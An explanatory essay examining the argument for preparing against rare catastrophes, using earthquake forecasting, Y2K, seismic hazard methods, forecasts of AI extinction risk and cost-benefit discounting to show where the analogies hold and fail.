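# Preparing for Rare Catastrophes: The Earthquake and Y2K Analogies and Their Limits

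## The argument and its two model cases

People who argue for preparing against rare catastrophes reason that if an event would be bad enough, a society should pay for readiness now, even though the event may be decades away. This argument appears in disaster planning, public policy and, more recently, writing about artificial intelligence. Its proponents usually add that societies already behave this way, and they cite as precedents the strengthening of buildings against earthquakes and the repair of the "Y2K" date fault in the world's computers before 1 January 2000.

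Disaster specialists define a hazard as a source of possible harm, such as a geological fault that can rupture. They define risk as the chance of a harm combined with its size, and mitigation as work done beforehand to reduce the harm, such as bracing a wall.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The event is possible.
2. If it happened, the loss would be very large.
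3. Preparation would reduce that loss.
4. Preparation takes time.
5. So distance in time alone is no reason to wait.

The first premise is weak as it stands, since almost anything is possible. It supports the argument only if "possible" means that the event has a significant chance of happening during the life of whatever one wants to protect. A seismologist could then refute the premise for a given town by showing that no active fault is near enough to shake it, and a programmer could refute it for a given machine by showing that the machine never handles dates.

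Premise 2 fails when the harm would be small, local or quick to repair. Some critics of the Y2K effort argued this and recommended "fix on failure", which means letting programs break and then repairing the ones that do. Past earthquakes support the premise. The 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles killed 57 people and caused $20 billion in damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chance of Big Bay Area Quake in Next 30 Years Is 70%*. A larger earthquake could do more harm. The US Geological Survey has modelled a magnitude 7.0 rupture of the Hayward Fault, which runs beneath the suburbs east of San Francisco Bay. It estimated roughly 800 deaths, 18,000 other injuries and more than $82 billion in property and business losses, according to *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, an essay by the blogger elmerdata.

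The third premise is false if nobody knows a measure that works, or if the known measures guard against the wrong failure. Knowing the cause of a failure helps a great deal in choosing a measure. An engineer who knows that a weak ground floor collapses first under sideways shaking knows to brace that floor. Preparation could also do harm, by making people careless or by raising the chance of the event itself. The earthquake case doesn't test whether preparation can raise that chance, because bolting a house to its foundation doesn't make a fault slip.

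Premise 4 can hold for one measure against a hazard and fail for another. The *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)*, an explainer from the Southern California Earthquake Center, advises Californians to store seven days' food and water and to consider bolting their houses down. A family can store the food and water in an afternoon, but strengthening a city's weak buildings takes years.

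The conclusion follows from the four premises only with a fifth, usually unstated, that the warning will be shorter than the time needed to prepare. A town that needed three years to get ready and could count on ten years' notice would have an excellent reason to put off preparing for a distant disaster. No such notice exists for earthquakes. A prediction has to specify the date, place and magnitude, and USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018* states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake and that the agency does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

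The argument rebuts only one reason for delaying preparation, that the event is probably a long way off. Someone who accepts every step may still wait because better methods are on the way or because the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Two precedents with little in common

The date of the next large earthquake is unknown, but the cause and the remedies are known. In coastal California the Pacific Plate grinds past the North American Plate, the faults between them lock, and stress builds until a fault slips. USGS's *Earthquake probabilities in the San Francisco Bay region* lists destructive earthquakes there in 1838, 1868, 1906 and 1989 and calls future large ones "a certainty". Those four came 30, 38 and 83 years apart, so the record doesn't show when the next one will come. The remedies (braced frames, bolted foundations, flexible pipes) are ordinary engineering that builders can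 apply at any time.

The date of the Y2K problem was known in advance. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would give a person born in 1965 an age of 34 in 1999 (99 minus 65) and minus 65 in 2000 (0 minus 65). Programmers had two main fixes. They could store every year with four digits, which meant converting the data and changing every program that read it. Or they could add a rule, for instance that two-digit years below 30 belong to the 2000s and the rest to the 1900s, which was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Both fixes were easy to understand, but most of the work was in finding every place where a program used a date, changing it, and testing the result against all the other systems that exchanged data with it.

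Earthquakes and Y2K involve different kinds of uncertainty. A Californian does not know whether a large earthquake will come in her lifetime, but has a fair idea of what it would do. A bank manager in 1997 knew exactly when the year 2000 would begin, but could only guess how many systems would fail and how badly. Historians and economists still disagree about whether the repairs were worth the money.

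Earthquake preparation is evidence that people will pay for protection against a disaster without knowing when it will come. Y2K is evidence that a long, dull, expensive repair can be finished on time when there is a deadline, but it was hardly a rare event, because the year 2000 was certain to arrive. People combine the two cases to describe a hazard that has no known date and a remedy that takes years. Neither case involves a hazard whose cause is disputed or whose remedy is unknown.

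### From a yearly chance to a lifetime chance

How rare is the model earthquake? The answer depends on the length of time one has in mind, and the arithmetic is short.

Let *p* be the chance that an event happens in any one year. The chance that a year passes without it is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent of one another, the chance that *T* years all pass without it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance of at least one event in *T* years is whatever remains:

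*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

Adding 4% a year over 30 years gives 120%, an impossible probability, because the sum counts a 30-year period more than once if it contains several events. The formula gives 71%, which matches the figure for a "25-year" event over 30 years in *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency services office (Cal OES). The 25 years is a return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. Return periods predictably mislead people. In the same table, a "100-year" event has a 26% chance of occurring within 30 years and only a 63% chance within 100.

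The formula also runs backwards. Given a chance *P* over *T* years, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A well-known example is the official forecast for the San Francisco Bay Area. Aagaard, Blair and colleagues (2016), in *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043*, reported a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region before 2043. The threshold and the period are conventions. California Geological Survey's *UCERF3* explains that 6.7 was the magnitude of the Northridge earthquake and that 30 years is the usual length of a home mortgage. Each whole step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 7.5 earthquake releases some 16 times the energy of a 6.7. USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* puts the 30-year chance in the Bay Area at 51% for magnitude 7 and 20% for magnitude 7.5.

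The chance of no magnitude 6.7 earthquake in 30 years is 28%. The thirtieth root of 0.28 is about 0.958, so the chance of one in any given year is about 4%. The table below gives the yearly chance for all three sizes and the chance over 80 years, roughly a lifetime.

| Magnitude, at least | Chance in 30 years (USGS) | Implied chance per year | Implied return period | Implied chance in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
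| 6.7 | 72% | 4.2% | 24 years | 97% |
| 7.0 | 51% | 2.3% | 42 years | 85% |
| 7.5 | 20% | 0.7% | 134 years | 45% |

These yearly figures are averages, because the forecasters did not assume that the chance of an earthquake is the same every year. *Earthquake Hazards 101*, a USGS primer, uses a constant average rate, so the chance of an event in ten years is the same however long the ground has been quiet. The Bay Area forecast also accounts for what SCEC calls fault "readiness", meaning that a fault is less likely to slip soon after its last slip and more likely to slip once it has gathered stress for a long time.

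In September 2026, ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that USGS had raised the 30-year chance of a major earthquake to 74% because more than a decade had passed without one. If the model assumed a constant rate, a quiet decade would not have changed the chance. ABC described the work as a new study, but The Inertia, a surfing magazine, reported that USGS recalculated the figure at the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s request and that the exact result was 74.1%. The yearly chance rose only slightly, from 4.2% to 4.4%.

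Older forecasts are similar. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave a 30-year chance of 70%, or about 3.9% a year, and USGS's *Is a Powerful Quake Likely to Strike in the Next 30 Years?* (2003) gave 62%, or about 3.2% a year. Seismologists have revised their models heavily over that time, but their estimates for the Bay Area have stayed close to one large earthquake roughly every 25 years.

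### Two meanings of "rare"

The Bay Area earthquake, the favourite example of a rare catastrophe, is therefore something a lifelong resident should expect to experience. In any one year it is unlikely, and about 96 years in 100 pass without one. An event with a 1% chance over an 80-year life has a yearly chance of about 1 in 8,000, more than 300 times smaller. People are much easier to persuade to prepare for a near-certainty than for an event that unlikely, and an argument for preparing for the first does not establish that they should prepare for the second.

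The example can be defended in part, because the odds for a single fault or a very large earthquake are lower than 72%, though still far from remote. The 72% covers an earthquake anywhere in a region that stretches from Santa Rosa to Monterey, and no single building feels every rupture at full strength. In the 2026 figures that The Inertia reported, the Hayward–Rodgers Creek system has a 34.3% chance of a major earthquake in 30 years. The San Andreas Fault, which destroyed San Francisco in 1906, has a 25.5% chance, or about 1% a year, which makes it a "100-year" event. Californians also plan for earthquakes larger than most of them will ever experience. California Geological Survey puts the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger anywhere in the state at about 7% in 30 years, or roughly one in six over a lifetime.

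An event may also be unlikely ever to happen because the hazard may not exist, and in that case the formula fails. Suppose someone holds a credence (a degree of belief stated as a probability) of 10% that a certain disaster is possible, and thinks that if it is possible, it has a 4.2% chance of happening each year. The average chance for the coming year is then 0.42%, which the formula compounds to 57% over two centuries. But their probability that the disaster ever happens cannot exceed 10%, however long the period, because they think there is a 90% chance that it is impossible. The formula is wrong here because it treats each year as an independent draw, while the doubt about possibility carries over from year to year. This problem does not arise with earthquakes, since nobody doubts that the San Andreas Fault can rupture. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, doubt about whether it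 is possible may account for most of the disagreement.

### Whether, how much, and when

People who use the argument often treat three questions as one: whether to prepare at all, how much to spend, and when to begin. The five steps mainly address the first. They make it hard to defend doing nothing on the grounds that the event is far away, but they don't establish how much to spend or when to begin.

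A Bay Area household has to decide separately whether to prepare for an earthquake, how much to spend and when to start. Water and tinned food are cheap and help in almost any emergency, so they are worth buying whether the yearly chance of a major earthquake is 4.2% or 0.7%. Beyond that, the right amount to spend varies. For the same loss, a yearly chance of 4.2% justifies spending nearly six times as much as a chance of 0.7%, and a family that plans to sell the house in three years has less to gain from a new foundation than one that plans to stay for thirty. When to start depends mainly on how long the work takes and whether there will be any warning.

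Both advocates and critics of preparation can confuse the question of whether to prepare with the questions of how much to spend and when to start. An advocate may show that doing nothing would be reckless, then present a particular budget as if the same reasoning had established it. A critic may show that the budget is too large or the start too early, then conclude that there was nothing to prepare for. Much of the dispute over Y2K involves the critic's mistake. A company may have overpaid for its repairs, or begun with the wrong systems, and still have had a payroll program that would have failed in January 2000 without repair.

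## How the chance of a rare disaster is estimated

The 72% forecast for the Bay Area is the chance of a large earthquake somewhere in the region. An engineer designing a hospital instead needs to know the chance that the ground under it will shake harder than the building can stand. In 1968 the American engineer C. Allin Cornell published a way to calculate this, which seismologists call probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Building codes in many countries now rely on it, and few other rare disasters have such a well-developed method for estimating their chances.

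### Adding up the ways a site can shake

The analyst first maps the nearby sources that could produce an earthquake, both known faults and wider zones for earthquakes that happen away from them. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026), for instance, divides the area around a site into source zones, each with its own yearly rate of earthquakes.

Next comes a law about sizes. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter noticed that small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion:

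log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

In the Gutenberg-Richter relation, log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* measures how active the area is, and *b* is usually close to 1. When *b* is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each whole step up in magnitude. An analyst can therefore count the small earthquakes in a place and extend the line to estimate the rate of large ones, even if nobody has ever recorded a large one there. The analyst still has to decide how large an earthquake the source can produce, which sets where the line stops.

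The third step uses a ground-motion relation to estimate how hard the ground at the site will shake for a given magnitude and distance. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site very differently, so the relation gives a spread of values. The analyst uses this spread to calculate the chance that the shaking would exceed a chosen level, such as a fifth of the acceleration of gravity (0.2 g).

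The last step is a sum. For each kind of earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly rate by the chance that it would exceed the level, and adds up the products:

λ(*y*) = Σ *ν* × *P*(shaking > *y*, given magnitude and distance)

Here λ(*y*) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds level *y*, *ν* is the yearly rate of one kind of earthquake, and the sum runs over every source, magnitude and distance. The table shows an example with invented numbers for a town with an active zone nearby (*a* = 4, *b* = 1) and one great fault far away.

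| Source | Earthquakes per year | Chance each exceeds 0.2 g in the town | Exceedances per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby zone, magnitude 5 to 6 | 0.09 | 0.5% | 0.00045 |
| Nearby zone, magnitude 6 to 7 | 0.009 | 10% | 0.00090 |
| Nearby zone, magnitude 7 or more | 0.001 | 50% | 0.00050 |
| Distant fault, magnitude 8 | 0.0025 | 10% | 0.00025 |
| Total | | | 0.00210 |

The total is one exceedance in about 476 years. Earthquakes of magnitude 6 to 7 contribute the most, about 43%, because smaller ones seldom shake the town hard and larger ones are rare. *Earthquake Hazards 101* repeats the calculation for 18 other levels of shaking and joins the points to draw a full hazard curve.

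Hazard maps usually state the result as a chance over 50 years. If exceedances come at a constant average rate λ, the chance *P* of at least one in *T* years is 1 − *e*^(−λ*T*). The return period, 1/λ, is therefore −*T* / ln(1 − *P*). For a 10% chance in 50 years this is 50 / 0.1054, or about 475 years, and for 2% in 50 years it is 50 / 0.0202, or about 2,475 years. The 0.2 g in the invented town is its "10% in 50 years" shaking. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Annual Probability of Exceedance*, from USGS, gives a shortcut for small chances, which is to multiply *P* by (1 + *P*/2) and divide by 50 to get the yearly rate.

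Engineers relate the strength of new buildings to shaking with a 2% chance in 50 years, according to EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*. That chance corresponds to an average of once in about 2,475 years. No instrument has run that long, so the estimate depends on extending both the size law and the ground-motion relation far past the data, which can make it too high or too low. *Statistical modeling of ground motion relations for seismic hazard analysis* (2012) criticises the usual bell-shaped curve for the logarithm of shaking because it leads to unrealistically strong motion at very low rates.

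Analysts partly account for the possibility that their models may be wrong by running the calculation with several rival size laws, maximum magnitudes and ground-motion relations, giving each a weight, and averaging the results. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), which borrows the earthquake method to study power grids, describes this technique, called a logic tree. A logic tree includes only the alternatives that somebody thought of.

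### Constant rates and accumulating strain

The formula with *e* assumes a Poisson process, in which the rate of events stays constant however long it has been since the last one. This is convenient but physically odd, since a fault that has just slipped has released its strain. In the main alternative, the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, strain rises steadily with random disturbances until it reaches a threshold and the fault slips. The model's parameters are the average interval between earthquakes and the "aperiodicity", the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Aperiodicity is 0 for a perfectly regular fault and 1 for a Poisson process.

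In a model based on the buildup of strain along a fault, the estimated probability of an earthquake rises every year until one occurs. In January 2026, a Japanese government panel raised its estimate of the 30-year probability of a great earthquake off Nemuro, Hokkaido, from around 80% to around 90% in a routine annual update, according to Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026).

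Parkfield, a town on the San Andreas Fault in central California, looked like an ideal place to test whether earthquakes recur at regular intervals. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast that the next would come around 1988. According to the USGS, they were 95% confident it would come between 1985 and 1993. To get so narrow a window, they had to explain away the 1934 earthquake, which came ten years early, by supposing that a smaller shock nearby had set it off and that the 1966 earthquake had put the fault back on schedule.

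Scientists surrounded Parkfield with instruments, but the earthquake they expected by 1993 came on 28 September 2004. *Comparison with the forecast*, from California's seismic network (CISN), lists the stretch of fault and the magnitude as correct. However, the rupture ran in the opposite direction from those of 1922, 1934 and 1966, and there was no small foreshock like the ones 17 minutes before the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, called the prediction a failure and argued that an earthquake of this general description was reasonably probable by chance alone. Simple arithmetic supports them, since at a constant rate of one earthquake in 22 years, a gap of 38 years or more has a chance of about 18%.

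*Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) reports no obvious precursors, although the earthquake was recorded by what was then the densest network ever to capture one of its kind. It concludes that reliable short-term prediction is still out of reach. With 2004 included, CISN gives Parkfield an aperiodicity of 0.44, about midway between perfectly regular and random timing. By that standard, the 2004 earthquake wasn't late. USGS is now preparing for the next one, and Hearn (2026), in *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake*, describes past intervals of 12 to 38 years but doesn't predict a date.

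### Two answers for the Nankai Trough

At the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, one tectonic plate slides under another and produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9. The written record of these earthquakes is about as good as any in the world. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) lists at least nine since 684, the last in the 1940s.

Until 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee published one headline figure, most recently "around 80%" within 30 years. The figure came from the time-predictable model, a version of the strain idea in which a larger slip means a longer wait for the next earthquake. The evidence was the uplift at Murotsu harbour, where the ground rises suddenly in each earthquake. *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), from the committee's parent body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, now puts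 the average estimates of that uplift at 1.83 metres in 1707, 1.13 metres in 1854 and 1.02 metres in 1946. The wait was 147 years after 1707 and about 91 years after 1854, or some 80 years per metre of uplift in both cases. At that rate, 1.02 metres implies a wait of about 82 years, which puts the next earthquake around 2028.

That is a great deal to hang on two intervals and one harbour. The estimates for 1707 and 1854 each have a standard deviation of about half a metre. Critics also complain that the old documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground, according to Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*

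In September 2025 the committee allowed for these errors and published two ranges. A combined model that keeps the harbour data gave 60% to 90% or more. The ordinary BPT model, which the committee uses for other offshore faults and which needs only the dates of the earthquakes since 1361, gave 20% to 50%. Both are 70% credible intervals, so even if a model is right, there is a 30% chance that the true value lies outside its range. The choice of model matters even more than these errors. With the old model's average interval of 88 years, a calculation that ignores the time since the last earthquake would have given 29% instead of 80%. The midpoints of the new ranges, 75% and 35%, correspond to yearly chances of about 4.5% and 1.4%, a threefold difference.

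The committee said it could not rank the two models scientifically, but it recommended emphasising the higher range on the principle of "act when in doubt", a policy rule that cannot be derived from seismology. The earlier practice was worse in one respect, because in 2013 the committee calculated 10% to 30% by the ordinary method but left that range in the explanatory notes, while the headline said 60% to 70%. Officials point out that both new ranges carry Japan's top danger rank, although that rank starts at 26% and the lower range begins below it. The mayor of Shizuoka called the gap between the figures "extremely confusing", according to Tokyo Weekender.

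Newer studies cast further doubt on the inputs to these estimates. South China Morning Post's *Japan's deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026) describes a seabed study that found the locked part of the boundary much more changeable than scientists had believed. In November 2026 researchers reported traces of previously unknown events in a sediment core from the Kumano Sea, according to the University of Tokyo's *Underwater record of "hidden" disasters discovered*. If past disasters are missing from the record, the average interval calculated from it is too long. As of July 2026, the official figure was still 60% to 90% or higher, according to South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026).

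### Where the estimates failed

The most serious failure came on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Tohoku in north-eastern Japan. The committee had estimated a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off that coast within 30 years. The actual earthquake released about 180 times as much energy. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion has since conceded that it had not properly assessed an earthquake of this size in its evaluation of the Japan Trench.

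Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu made this the main subject of *Why Earthquake Hazard Maps Often Fail and What to Do About It* (2012). They also cited the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China and the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, both in places that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe. They argued that mapmakers choose among poorly known inputs, rarely say how uncertain the result is, and hardly ever test a map against later earthquakes. They wanted mapmakers to state the uncertainties and to test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

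Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda replied the same year, in *Have Recent Earthquakes Exposed Flaws in or Misunderstandings of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis?*, that critics were blaming the method for faulty inputs. A few sites with stronger shaking than mapped also don't prove a map wrong, especially when a critic picks them because they were disasters. A "10% in 50 years" map is correct if shaking exceeds the mapped level at about a tenth of sites over 50 years. But this defence makes the maps very hard to test, because a full test takes 50 years and a single great earthquake produces hundreds of exceedances that are not independent. A correct method is also little help to the map's users if the largest magnitude put into it was wrong.

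The tsunami that followed the 2011 Tohoku earthquake is a different case, because Japan's government had estimated the risk beforehand. In 2002 its earthquake headquarters judged that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. It put the chance at about 20% in 30 years for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 engineers working for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied this judgement to the company's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. The plant was designed for waves of about 6 metres. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the matter further, and built no new defences. The 2011 tsunami reached a height of about 14 or 15 metres at the plant and flooded the emergency generators.

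Japanese courts have mostly sided with those who delayed acting on the 2002 estimate. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, reasoning that a sea wall based on the estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger wave that came. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, but the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025. In March 2025 the Supreme Court left in place the acquittals of two of the executives on criminal charges. In both the civil and criminal cases against the executives, the judges doubted that the 2002 estimate was reliable enough to oblige them to act.

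The reliability of an estimate matters in a criminal trial, but it is a poor guide for a plant operator. The 2002 estimate of 6 percent in 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year, while nuclear engineers commonly design for hazards of 1 in 10,000 a year. Someone who gave that estimate only a 1 in 20 chance of being right would still have faced a hazard of about 1 in 10,000 a year, assuming that the earthquake struck where it would do the plant most harm.

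### When the sum itself may be wrong

Doubt about an estimate can therefore matter more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a general argument about very small probabilities. An expert who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has shown only that it has that chance if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

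*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

Suppose the calculated figure, *P*(*X* | *A*), is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

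Assuming that one scientific argument in a thousand is flawed is not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Their test case was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had put one such risk below two in a billion per year, because cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions without harm. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, over a million times the stated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it ignored the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The collider ran for five years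 before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction, which lowered the bound to less than one in a trillion.

The possibility of an error in the calculation matters much only when the calculated chance is tiny. A small chance of error may change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, but it can greatly raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their own paper may be mistaken. Even if it has a 90% chance of being wrong, the revised estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original one in a billion.

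Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had co-written a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, objected that the one-in-a-thousand chance of error could apply "to everything". Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports Ord's answer that the reasoning should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose results people can put right afterwards. Trivial acts, such as dropping a pencil, are treated differently in the paper's argument. Nobody can name a mechanism by which dropping the pencil would end the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out.

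A more serious difficulty is *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the worked example falls to two in a billion, hardly more than the expert's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody can measure this probability, and they place the burden of proof on anyone who assumes a very low value. Their practical advice, which is less contentious, is to have others repeat the calculation and to find several independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. Mangano's analysis used several arguments: that microscopic black holes would decay, that if they did not they could hardly shed their charge, and that if both arguments failed, the long survival of dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds.

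### Disasters without a record

An asteroid strike has never destroyed a human city, but astronomers can estimate the risk by counting craters and tracking orbits. For some proposed catastrophes, there is nothing comparable to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) puts harms from advanced AI in this class and says that analysts not only lack data but also cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities. A drug regulator knows to check how often a drug causes liver damage, but analysts have no comparable list of harms for a technology whose worst failures nobody has yet imagined.

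Researchers have resorted to asking people for estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. He presents these as his own degrees of belief, to the nearest order of magnitude. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The response rate was 15%, according to elmerdata, so people who already worried about the question may have been more likely to reply.

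The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on ordinary political and economic questions. They argued for months, with money offered for good forecasts and persuasive reasons, but the two groups hardly converged. The median specialist gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

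Superforecasters and specialists had much the same information, so the gap between their estimates probably came from what each group assumed where the information ran out. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, and the base rate of human extinction is zero in some 300,000 years. Specialists are more likely to start from a mechanism, and to regard that record as uninformative because nobody has ever built a machine more capable than people. Specialists who choose to study a danger may also have worried about it beforehand, which would bias their estimates upward. In 2024 the institute studied 22 people from the two ends of the dispute, whose median figures were 20% and 0.12%, and again found that weeks of discussion changed their estimates little.

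Later evidence favors the superforecasters less than their record did. In September 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-range questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more, but an error about mathematics is weak evidence about extinction forecasts. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, some 1,700 forecasters now put the chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 at 2%, according to elmerdata. The corresponding tournament figures were 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters.

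Market prices cannot reliably estimate the chance of human extinction, because a contract on extinction pays nothing to a buyer who turns out to be right. Its price will therefore be too low whatever traders believe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments should not act on any of these numbers. They distinguish three ways of supporting a forecast. One can count similar past events, as an insurer does, but extinction by AI has no class of similar events. One can calculate from a tested theory, as astronomers do with orbits, but no such theory exists for AI extinction. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a guess in numerical form. A forecaster's good record on other questions does not make the guess reliable, because scoring rules give very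 small penalties for errors about rare events. Under the usual squared-error rule, a forecaster who says 1% for something that does not happen gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who says 0.01% gets a penalty of practically zero. Answering 20% on an ordinary question when the event does not occur brings a penalty of 0.04, which is 400 times the penalty for the exaggerated 1%. Someone could therefore overstate every remote danger a hundredfold and still rank among the best forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's personal estimate is not such a reason.

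The usual reply is that some estimate is unavoidable. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argues that giving a probability for a one-off event is a clearer way to say what "unlikely" says vaguely, and points to forecasters whose probabilities have matched outcomes over many different kinds of questions. A government that does nothing about a danger also acts as if its chance were low, with no better evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to treat the chance as zero. It does not meet the objection about scoring, because matching outcomes at 20% or 70% is no evidence that a forecaster can tell 3% from 0.38%. It also does not help an official decide how much spending or restriction of freedom an estimate with an eightfold spread can justify.

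Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to let outsiders examine the guesses. One team would write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, and insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism, estimating their losses from events such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in central Atlanta. Each new scenario would describe an event that had not been imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to curb both complacency and exaggeration, because people can more easily judge a detailed story implausible than a vague fear. The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, but an outsider could see which step in a scenario a judgement was about and dispute that step.

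## How much preparation is worth paying for

Economists decide how much to spend on preparation by comparing what a measure costs with the losses it would probably prevent. They start with the expected annual loss, which they calculate by multiplying the size of each possible loss by its yearly chance and adding the results. The method works best when the losses are limited and people can agree on a price for them, as with earthquake damage to an apartment building.

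Suppose the owner of such a building could strengthen it for $100,000. In any year there is a 2% chance of an earthquake that would do $500,000 of damage, and the strengthening would prevent 60% of that damage. The expected annual loss is 2% of $500,000, or $10,000, and the strengthening would reduce that by 60%, or $6,000 a year.

Over 50 years the savings add up to $300,000, but the owner pays now and most of the savings come much later. Money invested today would grow in the meantime, and people generally prefer to have things sooner. Economists therefore mark down future savings by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. At 3%, a dollar saved 50 years from now counts as 23 cents, and at 7% as about 3 cents. The value today of a saving *S* every year for *T* years at a discount rate *r* is

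*V* = *S* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)] / *r*

At a discount rate of 3%, $6,000 a year for 50 years is worth about $154,000 today, and at 7% it is worth about $83,000. Dividing these values by the retrofit's cost gives benefit-cost ratios of 1.5 and 0.8. The retrofit is worth its cost only if the discount rate is below about 5.6%. The official rule doesn't settle which rate US regulators should use, because the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use both 3% and 7%, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

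### Changing the inputs

The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The retrofit still costs $100,000, so it is worth paying for wherever the value is higher than that.

| Assumption | Saved per year | Value today at 3% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly chance | $6,000 | $154,000 | $83,000 |
| 2% chance, value at risk grows 2% a year | $6,000 at first | $232,000 | $109,000 |
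| 0.5% yearly chance | $1,500 | $39,000 | $21,000 |
| 0.5% chance, lives counted | $6,500 | $167,000 | $90,000 |

If the yearly chance of an earthquake falls from 2% to 0.5%, the saving falls in proportion and the retrofit costs more than it saves at either discount rate. It breaks even at a yearly chance of 1.3% with a 3% discount rate and 2.4% with a 7% rate. Seismologists often can't estimate the chance that closely. The two official models for the Nankai Trough imply yearly chances of about 4.5% and 1.4%, so at a 7% rate the retrofit would be worth its cost to this owner under the first model but not the second.

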